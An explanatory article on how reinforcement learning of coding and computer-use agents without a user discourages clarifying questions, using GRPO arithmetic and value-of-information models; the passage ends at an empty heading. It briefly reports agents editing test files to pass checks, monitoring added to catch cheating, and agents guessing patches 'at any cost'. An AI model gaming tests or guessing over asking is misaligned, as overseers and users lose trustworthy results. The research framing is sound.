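# Reinforcement learning for autonomous agents with no user to ask, and its effect on help-seeking

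## How agents are trained on tasks with no user present

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a mouse and keyboard, to work through a task over many steps. Developers improve these agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) call this agentic reinforcement learning when the model acts in a changing environment that it sees only in part. Earlier methods mostly scored a single response to a single prompt.

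Agents are mostly trained with no user to ask, although people who use the finished agent can usually answer its questions. People often argue that this teaches agents to guess, because a question to an absent user earns nothing and may lower the agent's score, while a guess sometimes succeeds. They may mean that training removes an existing habit of asking, that it never teaches the habit, or only that the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent asked. Each claim needs its own evidence, and all three depend on how the training environments work.

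### Asking, confirming and abstaining

In help-seeking, an agent asks a person for information, a decision or permission. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to add a cache to a program that fetches prices from a server. Neither the instruction nor the code specifies how long a stored price stays valid. If the agent asks, "How old may a price be before I fetch it again?", it is asking a clarifying question, which requests information that the agent lacks and needs for the task.

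An agent can request confirmation even when it has all the information it needs for the task. For example, an agent told to tidy up a database might find a table that no code uses, know how to delete it, and still ask for approval first. Abstention means declining to answer or act because information is missing or the task cannot be done properly. An agent that has to fix a crash on hardware it cannot reach might report that it cannot reproduce the fault, and submit no patch. Abstention needs no reply, so a program can score it without a user present.

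Products for everyday use give agents ways to ask or notify the user. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a coding agent's question tool. The agent may use the tool only for a decision that is "genuinely the user's to make", and not to ask whether it should proceed with a plan. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot with two tools for contacting the user. One asks a question and waits for an answer when the robot must choose between lookalike objects or needs permission to touch something personal. The other notifies the user without waiting for a reply, for instance when a task is beyond the robot's abilities.

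### Policy, rollout and reward

The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far in the task. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task under that policy. An outcome reward scores only the final result. Zhang and colleagues' general scheme also allows rewards for progress, but many recipes for training coding agents start with only a pass-or-fail reward.

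*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete training recipe in detail. The recipe raised the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for long attempts.

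To turn scores into changes of the model's weights they use a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO runs a group of rollouts on the same task and compares each with the rest. The advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Golubev and colleagues run ten rollouts per task. If three pass, seven fail, and no length deduction applies, the mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failing one about −0.65. The update makes what the model wrote in the passing rollouts more likely and what it wrote in the failing ones less likely.

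The algorithm applies this one number to every token the model produced in the rollout, without working out which step determined the result. If all ten rollouts pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different algorithm, direct preference optimization, on the same kind of data. It pairs a patch that passed with one that failed and trains the model to prefer the first. Whether a patch passes or fails still depends on unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code behaves as it should.

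### One coding episode

Each task in Golubev and colleagues' collection starts from a bug report on GitHub, a code-hosting site. One report, about the Python library DeepChem, describes a dataset whose listed dimensions don't change when the user removes rows. It includes a script that reproduces the bug, the script's output, and the output the reporter expected, which has nine rows instead of ten.

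The training system opens a sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the repository as it stood before the fix, and gives the model the text of the bug report. Each turn, the model writes some reasoning and exactly one command, and the sandbox runs the command and returns the output. The model might search for the faulty function, write a short script that triggers the bug, edit the source file and run the script again. A submit command ends the episode. The grader then runs tests, including a new one that drops a row from each part of a ten-row dataset and checks the dimensions that the library reports. The reference solution adds one line of code.

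After ten such attempts, the system computes the advantages and updates the weights, and the updated model makes the next attempts. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a rollout into three stages: preparing the machine, running the agent and calculating the reward.

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the same basic setup in a more recent system. They trained the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B inside three existing coding-agent programs, with a pass-or-fail reward at the end. They withhold the tests until grading because agents had edited test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4% before that defence was in place. One training run goes through 2,699 tasks three times, with eight attempts at each task per pass, for a total of about 65,000 attempts. In one of the three programs, the average attempt took about fifteen minutes. Having people answer agents' questions during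 all these attempts would take considerable labour.

Golubev and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding only success encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when a solution is unlikely. They write that agents in real use must recognise when to abstain.

### A computer-use task, and tasks where failure is correct

Computer-use agents work through the screen. *OSWORLD*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop software. In one task, the agent must update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent receipts. A setup script copies the files to a virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet. The agent receives the instruction and a view of the screen, responds with clicks and keystrokes, and sees the result. When it stops, a script fetches the saved spreadsheet and compares it with a reference copy. The score is 1 for success, 0 for failure,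 and in some cases a fraction for partial success.

OSWorld grades only the final state of the machine, as the research group Epoch AI notes in its review of the benchmark, so an agent that produces the right spreadsheet by an odd route loses no credit. Developers use OSWorld chiefly as a test, but its designers also built it for interactive learning, and Cao and colleagues show how to wrap its interface as a tool for a computer-use agent in training. A successor, OSWorld 2.0, has longer tasks and finer grading. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, each scored against many weighted checkpoints.

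Besides mouse and keyboard actions, the original OSWorld gives the agent three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL. None of them lets the agent ask the user a question, but FAIL is a form of abstention. The benchmark rewards it on 30 of the 369 tasks (8.1%), which are infeasible because they require a feature that the software has dropped or never had. *AnyAct* (2026), which reuses 198 of the tasks, including 21 infeasible ones, explains that the agent gets one point on an infeasible task if its final action is FAIL and zero otherwise. Most evaluations now leave out eight tasks that require Google Drive, and about 8% of the remaining 361 are infeasible.

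Other benchmarks have adopted the idea. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tests tool-using agents on a mix of feasible and infeasible tasks. Agents get credit only for completing feasible tasks and stopping on infeasible ones. Among nine models tested as single agents, GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 61.2%.

Tasks like these reward an agent for recognising that something is impossible, but not necessarily for recognising that an instruction is unclear. Epoch AI's reviewers discuss a task that asks for "the first textbox" on a slide to be aligned to the right. Several text boxes form one group, and "align" could refer to the box or to the words inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was usable. The grader accepts one reading. An agent that picks it can score, while an agent that declares failure gets zero, the same as for a wrong guess.

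XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, found cases where a task's wording determined whether it was possible. Downloading an image is feasible, but downloading it in the image editor GIMP is not. Some instructions did not make clear which was required, and a coworker given one of them would ask.

### When the model writes a message instead of acting

A model that has learned to converse may well ask a question during a training task. The software around the model determines what happens next, and published training recipes handle this differently.

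Golubev and colleagues try to stop the model from asking questions. In the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of every episode, they write "Do not ask any questions to the environment" and explain that the environment is an automated system that can only execute commands. If a reply contains no command that the software can extract, the model gets an error and uses up a turn. The first stage of training allows 40 turns, and each one past the tenth takes one thirtieth off the reward. The second stage allows 80, and each one past the tenth takes off one seventieth. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model is also trained to imitate its own successful attempts, but this training skips any turn that caused a formatting error, which would include a turn containing only a question.

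*EnvACE* (2026) also responds with an error message. It uses a language model in place of the tools and instructs that model to return an "invalid format" error whenever the agent's reply lacks the markers of a tool call.

In *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), which studies medical agents, the model chooses at each turn between calling tools and ending the rollout with a final answer. The format has no separate action for asking the doctor a question. The model could ask only in its final answer, which would end the episode, and the grader would then score the question as an answer.

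A third arrangement is the automatic reply. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, lets developers supply a function that responds whenever the agent sends a message instead of an executable action. In the example in OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* guide, the reply is an instruction to continue with whatever approach the agent thinks suitable and, in capitals, never to ask for human help. After two such replies, the next one also includes permission to give up and the command for doing so. This code is for evaluation, and developers who use OpenHands for training need not keep it.

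Some researchers don't state a rule for what happens when the model sends a message instead of calling a tool. Du and colleagues describe two failed runs which imply that a turn without a tool call ends the episode. In one, the model stopped making valid tool calls and wrote its shell commands in ordinary prose, and the average attempt shrank from about 19 turns to one. In the other, software that could not read the model's tool calls ended all 1,024 attempts after a single turn. Da and colleagues don't describe how their training loop handles messages, though they treat an attempt that yields no patch as a failure.

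*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which the agent writes Python code to operate apps. The description of the environment does not specify what happens after a turn with no code, but it does specify that an agent fails if it does not mark the task complete within 30 turns. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes a general loop in which a rollout ends when the model generates a special stop token or reaches the length limit. In that loop, a question ends the rollout if the model generates the stop token after asking it.

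None of these mechanisms gives the agent the fact it asked for, not even the automatic reply, which looks most like a conversation.

### Which tasks developers choose and buy

Because the agent has no user to ask about unclear instructions, developers look for tasks that are fully specified. Golubev and colleagues started with 21,336 tasks and kept 7,249. They removed tasks whose descriptions a language model had rated as unclear, and tasks whose tests refer to names the agent would have had to guess. Later they also dropped tasks the agent had never solved, which they considered probably unsolvable. These choices are sensible for getting a clean training signal, but they also remove cases where a clarifying question or an honest refusal would have been the best response.

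GRPO also gives developers a reason to drop tasks that a model always or never solves, because equal scores within a group produce zero advantage. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidate tasks and, after checking validity and complexity, kept only those that a screening model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Before this last screening, the model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, so most groups would have had zero advantage. A task that omits a necessary detail will probably be among those never solved, and so be removed, unless the detail is easy to guess.

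Commercial laboratories publish much less about their training tasks. The fullest public account comes from Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter. Sellers of environments include specialised start-ups and older data-labelling firms such as Surge and Mercor, and the laboratories also build their own. A typical environment is a copy of a website or office program with a set of tasks and an automatic grader. Interviewees mostly put the price of one task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

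The buyers mainly want a grader that the model cannot trick, so that a high score means the model solved the task. They also want tasks of the right difficulty, with a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so sellers need a person to show that it can be done.

Barber and Denain do not report how these environments respond when an agent asks a question. They report growing interest in training on multi-turn exchanges between agent and user. Published research already includes examples, such as *MUA-RL* (2025), which adds a simulated user to the training environment by having a second language model play the customer.

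## Why a question earns nothing when nobody answers

The coding agent that has to add a price cache doesn't know how long a stored price stays valid. Suppose a minute, an hour and a day are equally likely, the hidden tests accept only one of them, and the agent writes working code nine times out of ten once it has the right figure. Its chance of passing is 0.3 (a third of 0.9) if it guesses and 0.9 if it finds out first.

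Let *q* be the chance of success by guessing and *s* the chance with the answer. Let *a* be the probability that a question gets an answer, and *c* the cost of asking, on the same scale as the reward. An agent that asks and hears nothing can still guess, so asking has an expected reward of

$$a s + (1-a)\,q - c$$

Guessing straight away has an expected reward of *q*. Asking therefore beats guessing only if

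$$a(s - q) > c$$

If asking a question lowers the reward by 0.02, the agent with the cache gains from asking only if *a* exceeds 0.02/0.6, or one in thirty. Almost any real user would answer more often than that. In training with no user, however, *a* is zero, so the left side of the inequality is zero no matter how valuable the missing fact is.

The left side is also zero when *s* equals *q*, as on a fully specified task. An answer adds nothing there, so any penalty for asking makes the question a net loss, even if a user replies every time. Developers bring *s* close to *q* throughout a training set when they filter out unclear tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a language-model judge that explores each task's repository and checks whether the instructions are clear and the tests match them. Some of the flawed tasks depended on private Slack discussions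 that the agent could not read. Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal model's results on two coding benchmarks and left a third about the same, so developers have good reason to keep filtering.

Developers sometimes supply missing information themselves. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model from Meta, describes adding the hidden test to the prompt for tasks the model had never solved, which raised its success rate from 0% to about 30%. Later in training, the developers removed these hints so that the model would learn to solve the tasks from scratch. The model first received useful information without asking for it, then had to work without it.

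### What an unanswered question costs

With *a* at zero, the comparison comes down to *c*, which depends on how the training software handles a message that nobody will read.

If the software ignores the question and asking carries no penalty, the agent can expect *q* whether it asks or not. The reward therefore gives a model no reason to lose a habit of asking or to pick one up. An automatic reply like the one in the evaluation harness that OpenHands used to recommend comes close to this case, provided that the turn limit is generous and the reward doesn't depend on length.

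More often, the question uses up a turn, which reduces the agent's reward. Golubev and colleagues' first-stage deduction is one thirtieth, so the agent with the cache would break even if one question in 18 were answered. Under the later deduction of one seventieth, it would need an answer to one in 42. If nobody replies, the agent loses the deduction and gains nothing.

Some rewards penalize extra steps only when the agent succeeds. *Bench2Robust* (2026), which trains agents to recover from tool failures, subtracts 0.02 from the score of a completed task for each step beyond twelve. *Turbo Harness* (2026) trains a model that edits the software around a coding agent, and lowers that model's reward by 0.0125 for each step the agent takes on a solved task. The average penalty per step is smaller than these figures because steps in failed attempts aren't penalized. With a 0.02 penalty on successes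 only, the agent with the cache would break even if about one in 98 questions were answered.

An agent loses much more expected reward if its question ends the episode. Prime Intellect, a company that publishes software for reinforcement learning, documents a basic tool-using environment in which a rollout stops as soon as the model replies without calling a tool. An agent that asks about the cache there scores 0 and gives up the 0.3 it could have expected from guessing, which is fifteen times the 0.02 lost in the first example. The loss grows with the agent's skill. On a fully specified task that the agent solves nine times in ten, a question that ends the episode lowers its expected reward by 0.9, and filtered training sets consist largely of fully specified tasks. If a user sometimes replied but silence still ended the episode, asking would raise the expected reward only when *as* exceeded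 *q*. For the cache, the user would have to answer more than one question in three, instead of one in thirty.

Other details of the reward can make stopping to ask worse than guessing wrong. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) gives zero to any episode without a submitted patch, the same as for a patch that fails every test. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) subtracts 0.2 if the agent chooses to finish without having solved the task or successfully edited a file. An agent that stopped to ask before editing the code would score −0.2, while one that submitted a wrong patch would score 0. *CWM* gives 1 if the hidden tests pass, 0 if they fail but the patch resembles the reference solution closely enough, and −1 if the patch doesn't. An episode that ended in a question would have no patch to compare, so it would presumably get −1.

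*SWE-Master* (2026) penalizes agents less for running out of time or turns. The training system submits whatever is in the repository at that point and multiplies the resulting reward by a fixed factor. An agent that first wrote its best guess into the repository and then spent its remaining turns asking questions could still earn some reward.

### Eight attempts at one task

GRPO turns these scores into updates by comparing rollouts of the same task. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the cache. Seven guess, of which three pass and four fail. The eighth asks how old a price may be, the episode ends, and it scores 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The advantages are

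$$\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}\approx +1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.375}{0.484}\approx -0.77$$

Each rollout that guessed right gets an advantage of +1.29. The rollout that asked gets −0.77, the same as each rollout that guessed wrong. But the average advantage across all the guessing rollouts is about +0.11, so the update moves probability from asking to guessing, even though more than half the guesses were wrong.

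Implementations calculate the advantage differently, but the asker still ties with the wrong guessers. *SWE-Ladder* uses the sample standard deviation, which would give advantages of about +1.21 and −0.72 here. *CWM* doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives tasks of different difficulty different weight in the update. With a plain average, the advantages would then be +0.625 and −0.375, though *CWM* in fact weights the average by the length of the attempts. A penalty for stopping early breaks the tie. If the asker scores −0.2, its advantage falls to −1.08, against −0.69 for a wrong guess.

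A question that only uses up a turn can still receive a positive advantage in a single group. Suppose one of the eight rollouts asks, gets no answer, guesses correctly and scores 0.98 because of the lost turn. Two others guess correctly without asking, and five fail. The rollout that asked has an advantage of +1.26, and the other two successes each have +1.30. The update makes the useless question more likely, along with everything else in that rollout. The small penalty shows only on average, over many groups.

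If somebody answers the question in the original group and the asker then passes, four rollouts pass and four fail. The asker's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1 with no change to the reward function.

### Value of information

The inequality is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information: how much better a person can expect to do by deciding after learning a fact than by deciding now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language-model agents that must either clarify or commit. The agent holds a belief *b* about what the user wants, and *V(b)* is the expected utility of its best action under that belief. For each possible answer *y*, it works out its revised belief *b<sub>y</sub>* and the best action under it. The value of the question is

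$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost *c* of asking. For the cache, *V(b)* is 0.3 and each of the three answers would raise it to 0.9, so the question's value is *s* − *q* = 0.6. Dong and colleagues' rule is the inequality above with *a* set to 1. If the same action were best whatever the user said, the question's value would be zero, however unsure the agent was.

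*V* can reflect how much is at stake. In one experiment, Dong and colleagues gave 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for a correct medical diagnosis, so an answer that raised the chance of success by the same amount was worth ten times as much in the medical game. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a guess that would wipe out a customer's records loses the same one point as a guess that gets a date format wrong. This reward would therefore undervalue questions before dangerous steps even if the environment included a user.

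*Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people ask. Regret is the gap between what someone achieved and what they could have achieved had they known. With a pass-or-fail score, the expected regret of guessing is again *s* − *q*.

Dong and colleagues assume that the user replies, but roboticists have long allowed for silence. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022), a survey of a standard model for acting on incomplete information, describes early versions in which a robot incurs a penalty for asking a person for the full state of the world, and later ones in which the person's answers are uncertain. *HARPS* (2021) comes closest to the inequality. It gives the robot a fixed, known probability that the person responds and treats "no reply" as a possible observation, so a question is worth asking only if its value when answered makes up for the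 times when nobody answers.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. The person is available in each period with probability *a*, and a question stays open until they get to it. The expected wait is 1/*a* periods, so a low *a* means the question is delayed rather than lost. As *a* approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, and in training the agent reaches its turn limit before it gets an answer.

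Wang and colleagues also let the agent search for the missing fact, for example in old records. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point the agent should ask. In their example, the person is available half the time, the records have a 60% chance of containing the fact, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. If interrupting the person is at most 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, the agent should ask at once. If it is 3 times as bad, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8 times as bad, after three. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works.

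In the inequality, *q* should therefore be the chance of success after a sensible search. An agent trained without a user may then have a good reason to ask less. If it learns to find the right figure in the project's documentation and *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, a user's answer is worth half as much. A fall in the number of questions is evidence of harm only if the agent is also guessing wrong on things it could have asked about.

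A user who is present can also correct the agent afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a second way of getting information and compares the value of asking with that of acting and waiting for a correction. In the cache example, the agent picks the wrong figure two times in three. If the user always notices and the agent can then start again, acting first requires an average of two corrections for every three tasks, while asking first requires three answers. Acting first is therefore better if a correction is less than one and a half times as burdensome as an answer. That may well be true for a cache setting, but it clearly isn't for a deleted database. The pass-or-fail recipes described so far include no corrections either, so an agent trained with them cannot learn to tell these two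 situations apart.

### Where the premises hold

The derivation assumes that the agent can ask, that nobody replies, and that the grader scores only the result. The conclusion that a finished product will guess when it should ask also assumes that the habit of guessing carries over to settings with a user.

In many published recipes for coding agents, nobody replies to the agent's questions. In *CWM*, each software-engineering rollout contains one message from a human user, the issue description, and after that the model interacts only with the sandbox. But some agentic reinforcement learning includes simulated users. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trains tool-using agents in conversation with them, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains agents with both patient and impatient ones. The argument that a question earns nothing therefore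 applies only to environments where nobody answers, and a model may train in several kinds of environment before release.

*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarification skills in code agents, attributes some models' habit of asking questions one at a time to a lack of user simulation in training. This explanation is an inference from test scores, and it concerns agents that ask inefficiently rather than agents that don't ask.

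In some environments the agent cannot ask at all. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains a coding agent that must call one of five tools at every turn: view a file, edit a file, run a command, run the tests or submit the patch. The software blocks any output that does not fit the required format. The model never asks a user a question, so training cannot directly penalize asking with a negative advantage, but it also gives the model no practice at asking. Showing that training *removes* asking requires an environment where the model sometimes asks and is penalized for it.

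*MATCH* (2026) trains models to make the correct tool call and applies a fixed penalty when a required call is missing. A model that asked a question instead would incur the penalty, even if the question were sensible.

Scoring only the result is common. *HIL-BENCH* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) explains that under this scoring, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked to be certain. *The Verification Horizon* likewise observes that tests on software tasks typically evaluate only the final state of the repository. It adds monitoring of the agent's behaviour during the task to catch cheating, so developers can look beyond the result when they want to.

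A reward based only on the result can still encourage asking if a simulated user answers, because the agent that asks passes more often. *HIL-BENCH* consists of tasks from which annotators removed three to five essential facts. The tasks are designed so that reference models pass at most 5% of the time without asking, and at least one model passes close to 90% of the time with all the facts. Suppose an agent must fill four gaps, repeats or rephrases each question until it gets an answer, and loses 0.02 of reward per question. Asking then increases its expected reward if more than about one question in eleven brings a useful answer. In tests of four leading models from early 2026, between 26% and 57% of the questions they asked were relevant enough to get a useful answer.

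In practice *s* is lower than these full-information scores suggest, because the agent has to ask for the right thing and then use it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removed details from 500 software issues and gave the full versions to a simulated user. When the instructions required the agents to talk to this user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the complete issues, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. The value of a question also depends on what is missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of information affect success on software tasks and bases its training objective on the results. *CLEAT* (2026) trains a model on paired task outcomes to predict the value of a clarification, which is in effect an estimate of *s* − *q* for each question.

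*SpeakRL* (2025) is more doubtful, calling it uncertain whether simple outcome rewards can lead agents to ask consistent, meaningful questions. The inequality cannot resolve this, because it shows only which behaviour scores higher on average, not whether the model tries that behaviour often enough to learn it.

### Whether the habit carries over

The strongest objection to the argument is that, even if it is right about training, the effect doesn't carry over to settings where a user is present. A language model conditions each action on everything in its context, which often indicates whether anyone is there. A model trained under Golubev and colleagues' instruction not to ask questions could therefore learn to keep quiet in automated environments and still ask people for help, just as a student who stays silent during an exam still asks colleagues for help at work.

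Experiments on inoculation prompting give this some support. In this technique, developers fine-tune a model on examples of an unwanted trait while the prompt explicitly asks for that trait. Without the prompt, the model then shows the trait less than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that such models may learn to express the trait only when something in the context triggers it. By analogy, a model trained with an instruction not to ask questions could learn to hold back questions only when given that instruction. But these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples, and the paper leaves open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

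A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), offers a simple way to state the disagreement. Let *k* be training's effect on a trait in a neutral context divided by its effect in the training context. If training cuts the rate of asking by 40 percentage points where no user is present, and *k* is 0.25, the rate falls by 10 points elsewhere. The paper predicts that *k* will lie between 0 and 1 in many settings, but the objection holds only if *k* is close to 0.

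Later work gives reasons to doubt that it is. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried to confine unsafe behaviour to contexts containing a specially invented token, but several related cues in the prompt brought the behaviour out without the token, and synonyms for the token often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that suppressed behaviour returns most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state resembling the one it was in during training. That result is a correlation from one family of models and two behaviours. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for coding agents, because their work for real users closely resembles their training, with the same tools and similar repositories and bug reports.

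The objection also assumes that the model has some cue to learn from. In *CWM*, an episode opens with a message from a user, and a session with a real developer could open similarly. If nothing in the text distinguishes a user who has left from one who is waiting to help, the model has no basis for treating them differently. The instruction in Golubev and colleagues' prompt might therefore preserve the habit of asking better than a prompt that doesn't mention users. Developers could test this by training the same model with and without the instruction, then counting its questions when a user is present.

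How readily finished models ask questions depends on context. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the models they tested didn't ask unless prompted to, but could then ask useful questions. Scale AI, the company behind *HIL-BENCH*, reports that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex have almost opposite tendencies, with Codex asking more readily, and that guidance about when to ask improved performance. So the models still have at least some ability to ask useful questions. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and a user who has to tell the agent to ask must already suspect that something is missing from the instructions.

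A model that can tell perfectly whether a user is present must still learn to recognise which gaps in a task are worth a question, and it gets no practice at this if all its training tasks are fully specified.

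## How training treats an action the model rarely tries

Even when a user is there to answer and asking raises the expected reward, training can strengthen the habit only if the model sometimes asks. Leaving aside refinements such as limits on the size of each step, one GRPO update on a task with *N* rollouts changes the model's weights θ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i)$$

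Here *o<sub>i</sub>* is what the model wrote in rollout *i*, and the gradient is the direction in weight space that makes that text more likely. Every term in the sum comes from a rollout the model produced. If none of the eight attempts at the price cache includes a question, no term reinforces asking, however much an answer would have helped.

### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

When every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the weights don't change. Suppose a task is missing a detail, and a guess at it succeeds one time in a hundred. If all eight attempts in each group guess, every attempt fails in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups, not even to guess less. If the detail is as easy to guess as the cache setting, most groups contain a few successes, and the update reinforces the guesses that happened to be right. A model that only guesses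 therefore gets the least signal when the detail is hard to guess, which is when asking would help most.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs that went wrong, describes 156 training steps on a task the model never solved, with a gradient of zero throughout. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that the share of problems on which every attempt fails has a strong negative correlation with performance across training checkpoints (r = −0.86). But a weaker model would fail every attempt on more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm the lost training signal does.

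In a controlled experiment, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*) rewarded four pre-trained models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.52% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to 10.0%, Qwen2-1.5B rose from 0.31% to 0.71%, and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. The models differ in more than their starting rates, but the researchers also ran the experiment after fine-tuning each model on the quotation. Fine-tuning raised the starting rates to between 8% and 43%, and all four models then finished above 92%. Without fine-tuning, partial credit for near misses raised Qwen3-1.7B's final rate to almost 50%.

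*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found that GRPO didn't learn reliably in a text maze when the starting model rarely found the shortest path. A different training objective did better, so the difficulty depends partly on the algorithm.

### The key and the hammer

An agent that can guess or ask must choose between a familiar action and a rarer one that is sometimes better. None of the experiments above involves such a choice, but Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle around one in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*.

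The agent stands in a room whose exit is blocked by obstacles, such as a locked chest with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the hammer works and the key never does. When the key fails, the agent sees the message "nothing" in both worlds, so it cannot tell from the message whether it was unlucky or the world has changed.

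If a fraction ν of chests have changed, an ideal agent's belief that this one has changed, after *f* failures of the key, is

$$\pi(f)=\frac{\nu}{\nu+(1-\nu)\,0.2^{f}}$$

With ν at 5%, the belief π rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last try, the key works with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better bet once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. The agent should therefore try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

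The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a scripted Bayesian player, which switched tools with a probability equal to its current belief. They therefore knew exactly what habits the models started with and what the best decision was. They then trained the models with a version of GRPO that gave a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit and 0 otherwise.

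Before this training, the models hedged as the scripted player did. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, they put 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. After training, they put 10% on it after one failure, when the key is still the better bet, and 77% after two. For a rule that changes 30% of the time, where one failure is enough reason to switch, the probability on the hammer after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. Training moved the models towards the better bet whether that was the key or the hammer, although the key had won most of the rewarded games. If asking worked the same way, training with a responsive user would lead the models to ask more questions where the answer matters and fewer where it doesn't.

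### When the right switch is rare

The models in the first experiment already tried the hammer often. To make the switch from the key to the hammer rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games in the training data with games by a player that kept using the key until it had failed four times, which is too late for switching to help. They then ran reinforcement learning on ten starting models at each of seven levels of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts.

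When the data contained the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. In those 90 runs, training also cut the model's small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key and almost never had a successful use of the hammer to reward.

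Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often a group updates the model without including a rare kind of success. Let *m* be the chance that an attempt wins by any means and *w* the chance that it wins in the rare way. The probability of such a group is

$$(1-w)^N-(m-w)^N-(1-m)^N$$

The first term is the probability that a group contains no rare success. The other two subtract the groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because those groups don't change the weights. If 30% of attempts at the cache succeed, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds by asking, then more than nine in ten groups of eight update the model without including a success that came from asking. These updates make the successful guesses more likely, and because probabilities must add up to one, asking can become less likely even if it has never failed.

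Plyusov and colleagues found signs of this narrowing in Qwen2.5-7B, a real pre-trained model. They measured how often at least one of 256 attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. The rate was 75.0% after training with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Groups of eight, a common choice, did worst of the sizes tested. Very small groups often produce no update, and large ones are more likely to include the rare solution. Giving less weight to groups that mostly succeed raised the rate for groups of eight to 70.3%.

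### Counting successful groups

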